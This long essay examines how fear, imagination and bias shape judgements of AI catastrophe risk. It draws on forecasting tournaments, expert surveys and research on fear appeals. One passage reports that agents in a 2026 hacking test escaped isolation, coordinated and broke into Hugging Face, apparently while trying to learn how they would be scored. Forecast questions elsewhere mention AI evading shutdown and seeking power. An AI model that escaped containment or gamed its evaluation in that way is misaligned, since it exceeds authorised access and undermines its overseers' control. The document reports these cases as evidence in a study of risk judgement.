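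In an older experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) found that people largely overlook what is missing from a list. They showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, ending with "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8 per cent of failures to other problems. Another group saw the diagram with several major causes removed. They should have attributed about 47 per cent to other problems, but their average was only 14 per cent. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake.

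These findings support Pinker's suspicion that a longer list of dangers, like the one Agar and Vilaça want, would raise people's estimates. But unusual entries could lower those estimates. Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" was less likely than death from "disease", presumably because the examples made them think of uncommon ways to die.

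The formula suggests that describing both possibilities in equal detail would be a partial remedy. Someone who lists five ways AI could cause a catastrophe should also list ways it might not happen. For example, developers might find reliable tests, governments might slow the work down, or the systems might turn out less capable than feared.

### Explaining a failure before it happens

In *Back to the Future* (1989), Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain events that had supposedly happened already and events that might happen. People gave longer and more concrete explanations when they treated the outcome as certain. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference by itself.

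The psychologist Gary Klein built a planning method on this idea. In a *premortem*, team members imagine that their plan has already failed, and each writes down why. Klein claimed in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007 that imagining that an event has already occurred makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. But Mitchell and her colleagues had studied the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were correct.

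Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem by giving 178 people a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic at a university and asking them to evaluate it in different ways. A premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons. Lower confidence is an improvement if they were too confident to begin with, as planners often are. Nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment could not show whether the premortem found the right problems.

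An AI company could still sensibly hold a premortem before releasing a model, since finding a missing safeguard is worthwhile even if the chance of disaster was tiny. It should be more careful about asking the same team immediately afterwards how likely a disaster is. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995) found that people became less attached to an outcome they had explained if they then explained a different one, so the team could write an equally detailed account of a successful release before anyone estimates the probability.

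Dupuy advises people to treat a catastrophe as fated. Doing so may help them work out more of the ways it could happen, but it may also make them think it more likely, so they should not make forecasts in that frame of mind.

### Errors that make a danger look smaller

Neil Weinstein (1980) found that students thought they were less likely than their classmates to suffer most kinds of misfortune, a tendency psychologists call *optimism bias*. Respondents in the survey by Lu and colleagues showed it too. Comparing themselves with similar people on a scale from −4 to 4, they rated themselves on average 1.28 points less likely to experience bad events such as a car accident. They also thought they were less likely than others to enjoy successes such as doubling their income, so they were not optimistic about everything. In the study of terrorism after 11 September, people put the average American's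 chance of being hurt at about 48 per cent, more than twice their estimate for themselves.

Part of this bias may be an illusion. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn (2011) pointed out that most people do have a below-average risk of a rare misfortune. Suppose 5 people in 100 will get a disease, and everyone knows who they are. The average risk is 5 per cent, and 95 people can correctly say theirs is lower.

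This bias applies more directly to companies than to the public, because nobody can hope to be luckier than average if AI kills everyone. Each company's staff may believe that their systems are less likely to go wrong than a rival's, but the companies cannot all be the most careful. Coxon's account of Anthropic suggests a belief like this.

People's feelings also don't grow in proportion to the size of a loss. In a survey by William Desvousges and colleagues in the early 1990s, three groups said how much they would pay to stop birds drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. This resembles probability neglect, except that people ignore the number of victims. Together, the two errors could leave someone about as concerned by a large chance of extinction as by a small chance of a much smaller disaster.

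The psychologist Paul Slovic calls people's lack of feeling about mass death *psychic numbing*. Some of the evidence for it comes from a study by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in which people gave about twice as much money after reading about one named hungry girl as after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman (2023) repeated the study online with about 1,000 people and did not find the effect.

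Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) asked members of the public to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Only 23 per cent thought the difference in badness was greater between the last two than between the first two. This rose to 50 per cent when people were reminded to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they were told that the survivors would have a very good future. Jonas would have expected this, since people who thought about the future saw more to lose. But the questions were about how bad extinction would be, so people could have answered differently without changing their view of how likely it is.

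Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026) interviewed 13 people in fields such as finance, technology and public administration for *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*. They expected participants to deny or play down the risks from AI. Some did, but resignation was more common. Many knew about threats to jobs and privacy but thought they could do nothing about them, and one asked, "Why expend the effort?"

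Each participant also read a story about an AI disaster involving a discriminatory algorithm, stolen personal data or a blackout. Average agreement that AI is good for humanity then fell from 4.7 to 3.3 out of 10, and support for stricter regulation rose from 8.3 to 9.4. These changes do not show that people had been in denial. Meier and colleagues wrote the stories to provoke strong reactions such as fear, asked the same questions before and after, and had no control group. Carroll's results suggest that a vivid story could have moved even people who had judged the risks correctly. Support for regulation was also already high before the story, which would be surprising if people had been in denial.

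Meier and colleagues describe three ways in which people deny a risk. They blame it on a stigmatised group, trust in their special ability to manage it, or compare it with a risk that people already accept. An AI company that thinks it alone can be trusted with superintelligence may be denying risk in the second way. Pinker's comparison of the fear of AI with the fear that computers would fail in 2000 could be an example of the third, but it would also be a good argument if the two cases were alike.

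People can also give up options because they have too much faith in AI. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this on 1,305 people with a version of a philosophical puzzle called Newcomb's problem. Box A always contained $1, and Box B contained either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. An AI system had supposedly already predicted their choice, and had put $3 in Box B only if it predicted that they would leave Box A. Their choice could no longer change what was in the boxes, so taking both would always earn them $1 more than taking only Box B.

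In the first study, 41 of 100 people gave up the sure dollar when an AI had supposedly predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had supposedly filled the box. In a second study, of 601 people, 42 to 45 per cent gave it up with the AI and 15 per cent with a random process. There was no real prediction in either case. People's choices cost them, on average, between 11 and 43 per cent of what they could have earned, depending on what was in Box B. In a further study, 201 people played five rounds. Even when the AI predicted every time that they would take both boxes, 31 per cent took only one in the last round.

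Leaving the dollar behind may be rational. If the predictor were accurate, people who took only Box B would usually end up with more money, and some philosophers recommend doing so. The effect also occurs with human predictors. When Naito and Shirado described everyday situations such as a job interview, predictions by human experts influenced people somewhat more than predictions by AI. Naito and Shirado also didn't ask people to list the futures they considered, but inferred from their choices that the range had narrowed.

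Their experiments were about AI predicting an individual's behaviour, not about whether AI is dangerous, but they suggest how a confident forecast might discourage people from using choices they still have. The same may be partly true of Meier's participants, who saw the rise of AI as inevitable, and of someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone.

### How far the findings apply to people who work on AI

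Most experiments on fear differ from the situation of an AI researcher. Wake and colleagues examined *incidental* fear, which is unrelated to the risk being judged. A student who watches a frightening film and then gives a higher estimate of her chance of a car accident is making a mistake, because the film contains no information about her driving. But a researcher may fear AI because she has watched a system deceive its testers. Her fear and her high estimate of the risk then have the same cause, so a correlation between them would not show that fear had distorted her estimate.

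Researchers have also lived with their fear for years, whereas the fear caused by a film clip fades quickly. Studies of people with anxiety disorders may be a better guide to lasting fear. Wake and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.33 in those studies, roughly twice as high as in comparable studies of other people. But the results varied widely, and worrying about AI is not an anxiety disorder.

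Suppose that the laboratory findings do apply, and that experts' estimates of the chance of extinction typically differ from the middle estimate by a factor of ten (one standard deviation). By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.22 would mean that someone whose fear is one standard deviation above average gives an estimate about 1.7 times as high as someone with average fear, such as 10 per cent instead of 6, which is worth correcting. But fear would have to be about nine standard deviations higher to account for the hundredfold difference between 0.1 per cent and 10 per cent, so experts who disagree by that much probably do so for some other reason.

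The findings on imagination apply to experts more directly, because some of the participants were experts. Tversky and Kahneman tested professional forecasters, and Fischhoff tested car mechanics. Philip Tetlock (2005) asked specialists in politics to consider detailed scenarios for countries they knew well. Their probability estimates for the separate possibilities added up to far more than 100 per cent. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were the most affected, apparently because they could see how each scenario might come true.

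AI researchers may be especially prone to judging an outcome more likely because they have imagined it, since they can't check their estimates against past cases as a mechanic can with battery failures. Many have spent years reading and writing stories about how AI could go wrong. Others have spent as long imagining the diseases it will cure and the companies it will create, and Carroll's results give no reason to think that imagining good outcomes has a weaker effect.

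Psychologists could fairly easily study AI researchers directly by asking them at random times over several months how afraid they felt and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. If the same person's estimate rose on days when they felt afraid but there had been no news, that would be much better evidence of bias than students' answers about imaginary electric shocks.

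## Who has forecast AI better, the worried or the unworried

If fear distorts people's judgement, those who worry about AI should make worse forecasts than those who don't. Some forecasts that both groups made in 2022 and 2023 have now come due, which allows a first check. The check is indirect because researchers sorted forecasters by how much risk they saw and did not measure fear, so someone who saw high risk but felt calm counts as worried.

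Forecasts of what AI will be able to do need to be scored separately from forecasts of the harm it will cause. Someone can correctly predict that an AI system will win a mathematics medal and wrongly predict that its successors will kill people. Most of the AI forecasting questions resolved so far are about ability.

### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that studies prediction, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, or *superforecasters*, people whose short-range predictions had been unusually accurate. Participants forecast alone at first, then in teams made up only of specialists or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. According to *Results from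 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, FRI designed the four stages to reward both accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other participants' forecasts.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the typical (median) estimates of the danger from AI by 2100:

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
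| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

"Catastrophe" meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts thought extinction was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and four months of discussion barely changed either group's estimates.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the participants who saw the most risk from AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated other people's long-range estimates. Karger and colleagues point out that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, and suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think when nobody can soon prove them wrong.

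This is the tournament's best evidence that worry distorts judgement, but the extreme long-range forecasts have another explanation. Someone who expects the danger to begin when AI surpasses people, perhaps in 2040, should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. This explains the mistake about other people's estimates less well, but people commonly overestimate how many others share their opinions, whether or not they are worried.

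### How the short-term questions turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, those with known answers by the middle of 2025. AI had advanced faster than either group expected. Three of the questions concerned standard tests of AI models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, which happened in July 2025. The two groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

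| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four. Dividing the probability the experts gave each result by the probability the superforecasters gave it shows how strongly that result favours the experts. The ratio is highest for the Olympiad, at nearly four to one. If the four results were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65 to one, but they all reflect the same rapid progress, so the true figure is probably far lower.

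The forecasts on green technology are a reason for caution about declaring the worried better forecasters. As with AI, specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but here they were further from the truth. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The specialists' more accurate forecasts on AI may simply reflect a tendency to expect fast progress in their own field.

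Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and the difference between them was small enough to be chance. Both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did no better than rules that assume nothing will change or that the current trend will continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

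FRI also compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. If worry impaired people's judgement in general, the least accurate forecasters should have seen the most danger. This is the most direct test of that claim so far, and the results contradict it. They don't favour the worried either, because the most accurate forecasters did not see more danger than the rest. Many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, so the test could miss people whose judgement fails only on that subject.

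Experts seem to have kept underestimating AI. In 2026, FRI said recent test results suggested that the median expert on its newer forecasting panel was substantially underestimating progress. This counts against anyone who expects AI to advance slowly, including people who worry about it for other reasons. Faster progress does not show that AI will do more harm, but it leaves less time to learn how to prevent harm.

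### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for worrying about AI. In April and May 2023, FRI paid a smaller group to spend much longer on it. The group included 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried researchers who worked on AI safety or knew the subject well. Participants debated on a forum and in video calls between one person from each side, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

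The sceptics and the worried participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to respond to AI, not because the sceptics had persuaded them.

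By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. They also agreed about how capable AI would become. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields.

Their disagreement was largely about timing. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI, such as the loss of half the population, at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40 per cent. The sceptics also took the smaller chance this century seriously. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

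The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and they reasoned that killing everyone would require many things to go wrong in a short time. The worried participants started from the view that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see a real system do something dangerous.

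Participants then looked for events before 2030 that would change people's minds. In one of the best candidates, METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and evade being switched off outside the laboratory. The worried group gave this a 25 per cent chance and the sceptics 1 per cent. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe would rise tenfold, to just 1 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether it happened should narrow the gap between the estimates of a typical pair, one worried and one sceptical, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

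The most informative question for each side was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. For the sceptics these were superforecasters, and for the worried group they were alignment researchers. This could reflect tribal loyalty, or a sensible guess that trusted colleagues would change their minds only if they had learned something important.

### Marking both sides' predictions

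People who worry about AI have long predicted that systems will go beyond what their developers authorised when doing so helps them score well. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from the outside world got out, coordinated with one another, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test would be scored.

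The worried deserve credit for a forecast they made in the 2023 project. They gave a 30 per cent chance that by 2030 a developer would try to disable one of its own expensive AI systems because it had sought power, while the sceptics gave 5 per cent. Whether the Hugging Face incident counts is debatable, because the agents appear to have been seeking information about a test rather than power. The incident also does not meet the condition in the METR question, because OpenAI could still stop its agents.

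The attack also gives sceptics some support. One of their arguments was that dangers would become obvious while still small enough to deal with, and investigators learned a good deal from this attack, which fell far short of a catastrophe. Companies may or may not act on those findings.

The sceptics have done better so far on biological weapons. Many people feared that chatbots would give novices the practical skills to make a dangerous virus. Active Site, a research organisation, tested this in a randomised trial published in 2026. It asked 153 novices to carry out harmless laboratory tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 novices who could use AI models as well as the internet completed the main series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

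That result is reassuring but weak, because so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group also did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, though chance could explain this. The novices used models from mid-2025, which are much less capable than today's. The trial also didn't test whether AI could help someone who already has laboratory training.

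The best-known worried forecast about the speed of AI is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with several colleagues in April 2025. In it, an AI company has a superhuman programmer by March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measures they could quantify had been roughly 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. If that ratio held, the superhuman programmer would arrive about a year late.

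*AI 2027* therefore predicted faster progress than has occurred, as critics had said. Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their own forecast, but their finding is easier to trust because it counts against them. Progress at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace is still much faster than the superforecasters expected in 2022, when their median date for the Olympiad gold medal was 2035. The most worried forecasters have so far made the smaller error about speed. The scenario's most frightening prediction, that AI might kill everyone around 2030, cannot be checked yet.

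### Knowledge, assumptions or temperament

Both sides have made mistakes and neither has persuaded the other, so something besides forecasting skill must divide them. One possible explanation is knowledge. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on or study AI, about a tenth of those he emailed. Their opinions fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to think catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch off a badly behaved system. Others saw future AI as an agent that would develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

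People in the first cluster knew less about AI safety research. One of Field's test terms was *scalable oversight*, methods of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew the term well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Another term was *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same useful things, such as resources. It was known well or fairly well by 21 per cent, while 63 per cent had at most heard of it.

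Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That is possible, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. About a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, who knew the terms and mostly rejected the idea of a reliable off switch. Most of these researchers came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the survey, and they could account for much of the link between unfamiliarity and scepticism. The link was also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief.

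The more worried respondents were slightly less familiar with some standard ideas in machine learning, so someone could as easily argue that they worry because they don't know how AI works. Field also had participants read one of four articles, ranging from a vivid account of the near future to an ordinary news story that never mentioned extinction. Opinions changed little whichever article people read, so a single dramatic story probably did not cause the worry among the experts he surveyed.

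The second candidate is assumptions about how AI will develop. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, an interview programme about technology and science. They used language models to break each guest's argument into its premises, then compared optimists with pessimists on the same topic. They classified each premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

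Koçak and colleagues looked for the disagreements about existential risk that did not depend on any other disagreement. Claims about cause and effect made up 40 per cent of these disagreements but 29 per cent of all the premises. Forecasts made up 26 per cent of the disagreements and 11 per cent of the premises. Facts about the present were much less divisive, making up 19 per cent of the disagreements and 39 per cent of the premises. Values were also much less divisive, making up 11 per cent of the disagreements and 17 per cent of the premises.

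Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how AI will develop. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to build safeguards, and thinks well-behaved AI systems will protect people from harmful ones. Yampolskiy thinks superintelligence can never be reliably controlled. He expects systems that rewrite themselves, and points out that people get no second chance after extinction.

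This agrees with what Rosenberg and colleagues found by a different method. Temperament could still play a part, because frightened and confident people would both express their views as forecasts and claims about causes. Koçak and colleagues say they did not study why people hold their opinions. Podcast guests also choose what to say, and those invited may be unusually articulate.

The tournament offers limited evidence about whether temperament explains worry about AI. The experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for extinction from nuclear weapons and disease, but the difference was much larger for AI. A general tendency to expect the worst may explain part of the gap on AI, but most of it seems to come from beliefs about AI in particular. A personality questionnaire before the next tournament would help to show how much temperament explains.

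### What the survey numbers mean

Critics say that surveys of AI researchers word their questions in ways that exaggerate the researchers' concern. *Scientific American* reported such criticism of an AI Impacts survey in January 2024, under the headline "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks". Scher cited the same survey for his figure of about 10 per cent.

The complaint has some merit. AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5 per cent. It asked others how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10 per cent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. The researchers seem to have committed the conjunction fallacy, as Tversky and Kahneman's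 forecasters did. Both questions also included futures in which people survive but are disempowered, so neither figure is an estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

The format of the answer may matter even more. FRI asked some members of the public for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the typical answer was a few per cent. It asked others for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, and gave them examples of rare events for comparison, and their typical answer was less than one in a million. Few people have a settled estimate before someone asks, and 1 per cent may be the smallest percentage that occurs to them.

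*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains how one person could reasonably give two different probabilities for the same event. In its example, you know that one side of a die has a star and two do not, but you know nothing about the other three. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, you might say 1/6, because you can vouch for only one side. If they ask whether a star could come up, you might say 4/6. CSET recommends reporting both kinds of figure when the main problem is ignorance. A researcher who says there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction may mean that she can't rule it out, while one who says 0.1 per cent may mean that she has seen almost no positive evidence for it.

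Agree-or-disagree statements have a similar weakness. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Campaigners on either side could accurately quote one of these figures to support their case.

Question wording can't explain the gap between experts and superforecasters in the tournament, because both groups answered the same questions. Wording effects are a good reason to distrust the exact figures in any survey, but they give little reason to think that the worried and the unworried really agree.

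### Past predictions of doom

One of the sceptics in FRI's 2023 project thought the worried group spent too much time on "doom-loop scenarios" and compared these to the alarm over computers in the year 2000. Many people are persuaded by the argument that preachers, scientists and campaigners have repeatedly predicted disasters that never came, so the latest prediction is probably wrong too.

Worried forecasters have certainly been wrong many times. The American preacher William Miller calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return by 1844. In 1960, the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years if the arms race continued. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. In AI, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, in February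 2019 because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive text. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Miller's failure is weak evidence against a forecast based on experiments. Ehrlich's is more relevant to AI, because he was a scientist who extended a trend and underestimated how people would respond, in his case by growing far more food. A fair list would also include warnings that came true, such as those from engineers and journalists that a strong hurricane could flood New Orleans, and dismissals that proved wrong. In 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine", twelve years before the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

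Even a poor record would not justify ignoring the next warning. If 19 out of 20 serious warnings by scientists turn out to be false alarms, someone who knows nothing else should give the next one a 5 per cent chance of being right. That is higher than the 3 per cent chance of extinction that the tournament's AI experts gave.

Some apparent false alarms were successful warnings, of the kind that troubled Dupuy. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer, governments agreed to phase them out in 1987, and the worst predictions did not come true. The Year 2000 computer bug is harder to judge. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and very little went wrong, but countries such as Italy, which had prepared much less, also had few problems. That suggests some of the money was wasted, although those countries also benefited from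 software that foreign companies had already repaired. GPT-2 is a clearer false alarm, because OpenAI eventually released the whole model and the feared surge in deception did not follow.

Predictions of extinction are also hard to score because only survivors can look back on them, a difficulty Torres mentioned in reply to Pinker. If 1,000 civilisations each receive ten warnings of extinction, and each warning has a 50 per cent chance of being right, about one civilisation will survive all ten. Its historians will see ten false alarms, the same record they would have if the civilisation had never been in danger, and may well mock the next warning.

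Survivors can therefore never observe their own extinction, but their survival may still be evidence of how much danger they faced. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, if half of all civilisations were safe and the other half were almost certain to die out, almost all of the survivors would be from the safe half. Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning applies to humanity, which has only one history to examine.

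Humanity's long survival is evidence mainly about dangers that were present all along. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) used the roughly 200,000 years that humans have existed to estimate that the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, is almost certainly less than 1 in 14,000 a year. Nobody can do the same for advanced AI, because humanity has lived with it for only a few years.

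Waiting until 2100 would not settle the matter either. Scott Alexander (2023), in *The Extinction Tournament*, pointed out that humanity's survival would hardly show whether 3 per cent or 0.4 per cent was the better estimate of extinction risk. Those estimates imply survival chances of 97 and 99.6 per cent, so survival would favour the lower estimate by less than 3 per cent. Even between the worried group's 20 per cent and the sceptics' 0.12 per cent, survival would favour the sceptics by only about five to four.

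Smaller events can show much sooner which side forecasts better, and the next large set of tournament questions comes due in 2030. Participants in the 2023 project chose events that would be likely to change their minds, and most of these also have a 2030 deadline. They include an AI system influencing an election on its own initiative, and AI systems killing people in two separate incidents, the second worse than the first.

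## What frightening messages do to attention and behaviour

People who think AI is dangerous usually want others to do something about it, so they have to decide how alarming to be. Psychologists use the term *fear appeal* for a message that tries to frighten people into acting. In experiments, most about health, fear appeals make people somewhat more likely to follow the accompanying advice, especially if they are also told that the advice works. Warnings about AI often come with no advice, or with advice that only a government could follow.

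### Witte's two judgements

Frightening messages can fail in several ways. In 1953, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave school pupils lectures on tooth decay and found that the least frightening lecture changed their habits most. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts the three defences they described against an upsetting message: some people stop paying attention, some turn against the speaker, and some forget the message or play down the danger.

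Kim Witte, who studied health communication, tried to explain in 1992 why the same warning sends one person to the dentist and makes another change the subject. In her *extended parallel process model*, someone who hears a warning makes two judgements, one after the other:

1. **How big is the threat?** She considers how bad the harm would be (*severity*) and how likely it is to happen to her (*susceptibility*). If the threat seems small, she ignores the message and goes no further.
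2. **Can I do anything about it?** She considers whether the recommended action would work (*response efficacy*) and whether she could carry it out (*self-efficacy*).

If a threat seems large and an action against it seems both useful and possible, people try to reduce the danger, which Witte called *danger control*. If the threat seems large but they see no way to reduce it, they try to reduce their fear instead. This is *fear control*, and it includes denying the danger, avoiding the subject and resenting the person who raised it.

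The model implies that a campaigner can make things worse by adding fear. People who are already frightened but see no way out need to hear about a remedy, and a more vivid account of the danger would only give them more fear to get rid of.

### What the experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest review, combined 248 samples from 127 articles, covering 27,372 people. Each study compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. On average, the frightening message moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations towards what it recommended. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone who saw the frightening message has about a 58 per cent chance of scoring higher than someone who did not, compared with 50 per cent if the message had no effect.

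Some kinds of message had larger effects than others:

| Kind of message | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| States that people can act, or that acting helps | 0.43 |
| Does not state this | 0.21 |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 |
| Stresses both severity and personal risk | 0.39 |
| Stresses neither | 0.12 |

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no kind of message that reliably backfired. Highly frightening messages were no more or less effective than moderately frightening ones, although that comparison used only 21 samples.

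Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had reached a less favourable conclusion in 2013. They included only the six experiments they found that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour, not just thoughts or intentions. Threatening messages changed behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations when efficacy was high, but had no detectable effect when it was low. Kok, Peters and others repeated the argument in 2018, calling faith in fear appeals a "false belief", and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists seven published comments on their article. Organisations also disagree: the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work.

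Much of this dispute is about which studies should count. Six studies are too few to show that fear does nothing without efficacy, since they could easily have missed a small effect. But Peters and his colleagues have a good reason to insist on behaviour, because people's stated intentions are easier to change than their actions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study checked whether people had been vaccinated. It used a flipchart about tetanus, and adding frightening material made no difference to how many people had the injection.

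The two sides also mean slightly different things by a message "without efficacy". A smoker who sees a poster of a diseased lung already knows that quitting would help, so the poster doesn't have to say so. In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) therefore separated messages that don't mention efficacy from messages that cast doubt on it, such as a warning that people can catch HIV even if they use a condom.

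Their review covers 158 comparisons and 19,736 people. Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.35 when they stated that the recommended action works and 0.18 when they did not mention this. Contrary to Witte's model, telling people they could carry out the action made no clear difference, though hardly any experiments had tested that on its own. Messages that cast doubt on whether the action works still had a small positive effect (0.23), although the model predicts that people will respond with denial. Only 17 comparisons used such messages, partly because many researchers think it unethical to discourage people from protecting themselves.

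In another 19 comparisons, everyone saw a frightening message, but only some people also read that they could do something useful about the danger. Those people scored 0.79 standard deviations higher on intentions and behaviour, more than twice the average effect of the frightening messages themselves. This suggests that a campaigner with limited space should give more of it to the remedy.

Witte therefore seems right that efficacy matters, but probably wrong that frightening people without it usually backfires. The role of fear is less certain. Only 71 of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' review included a measure of how afraid people felt. Frightening messages also tend to contain more information about the danger, and someone who learns that a disease is common and deadly has a good reason to get vaccinated even if she feels calm.

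In these experiments, a message also counts as effective if people follow its recommendation, wise or not. A terrifying leaflet that persuaded thousands to buy a useless pill would be a success by this standard. The research can therefore help campaigners persuade people, but it doesn't show whether a campaign deserves to succeed.

### What an ordinary person can do about AI

People can't protect themselves from superintelligence by acting alone, as they can from tetanus by getting an injection. An ordinary person can vote, write to a legislator, sign a petition, join a protest, give money, or turn down a job at an AI company. Each of these helps only if many other people do it too and a government or company then responds.

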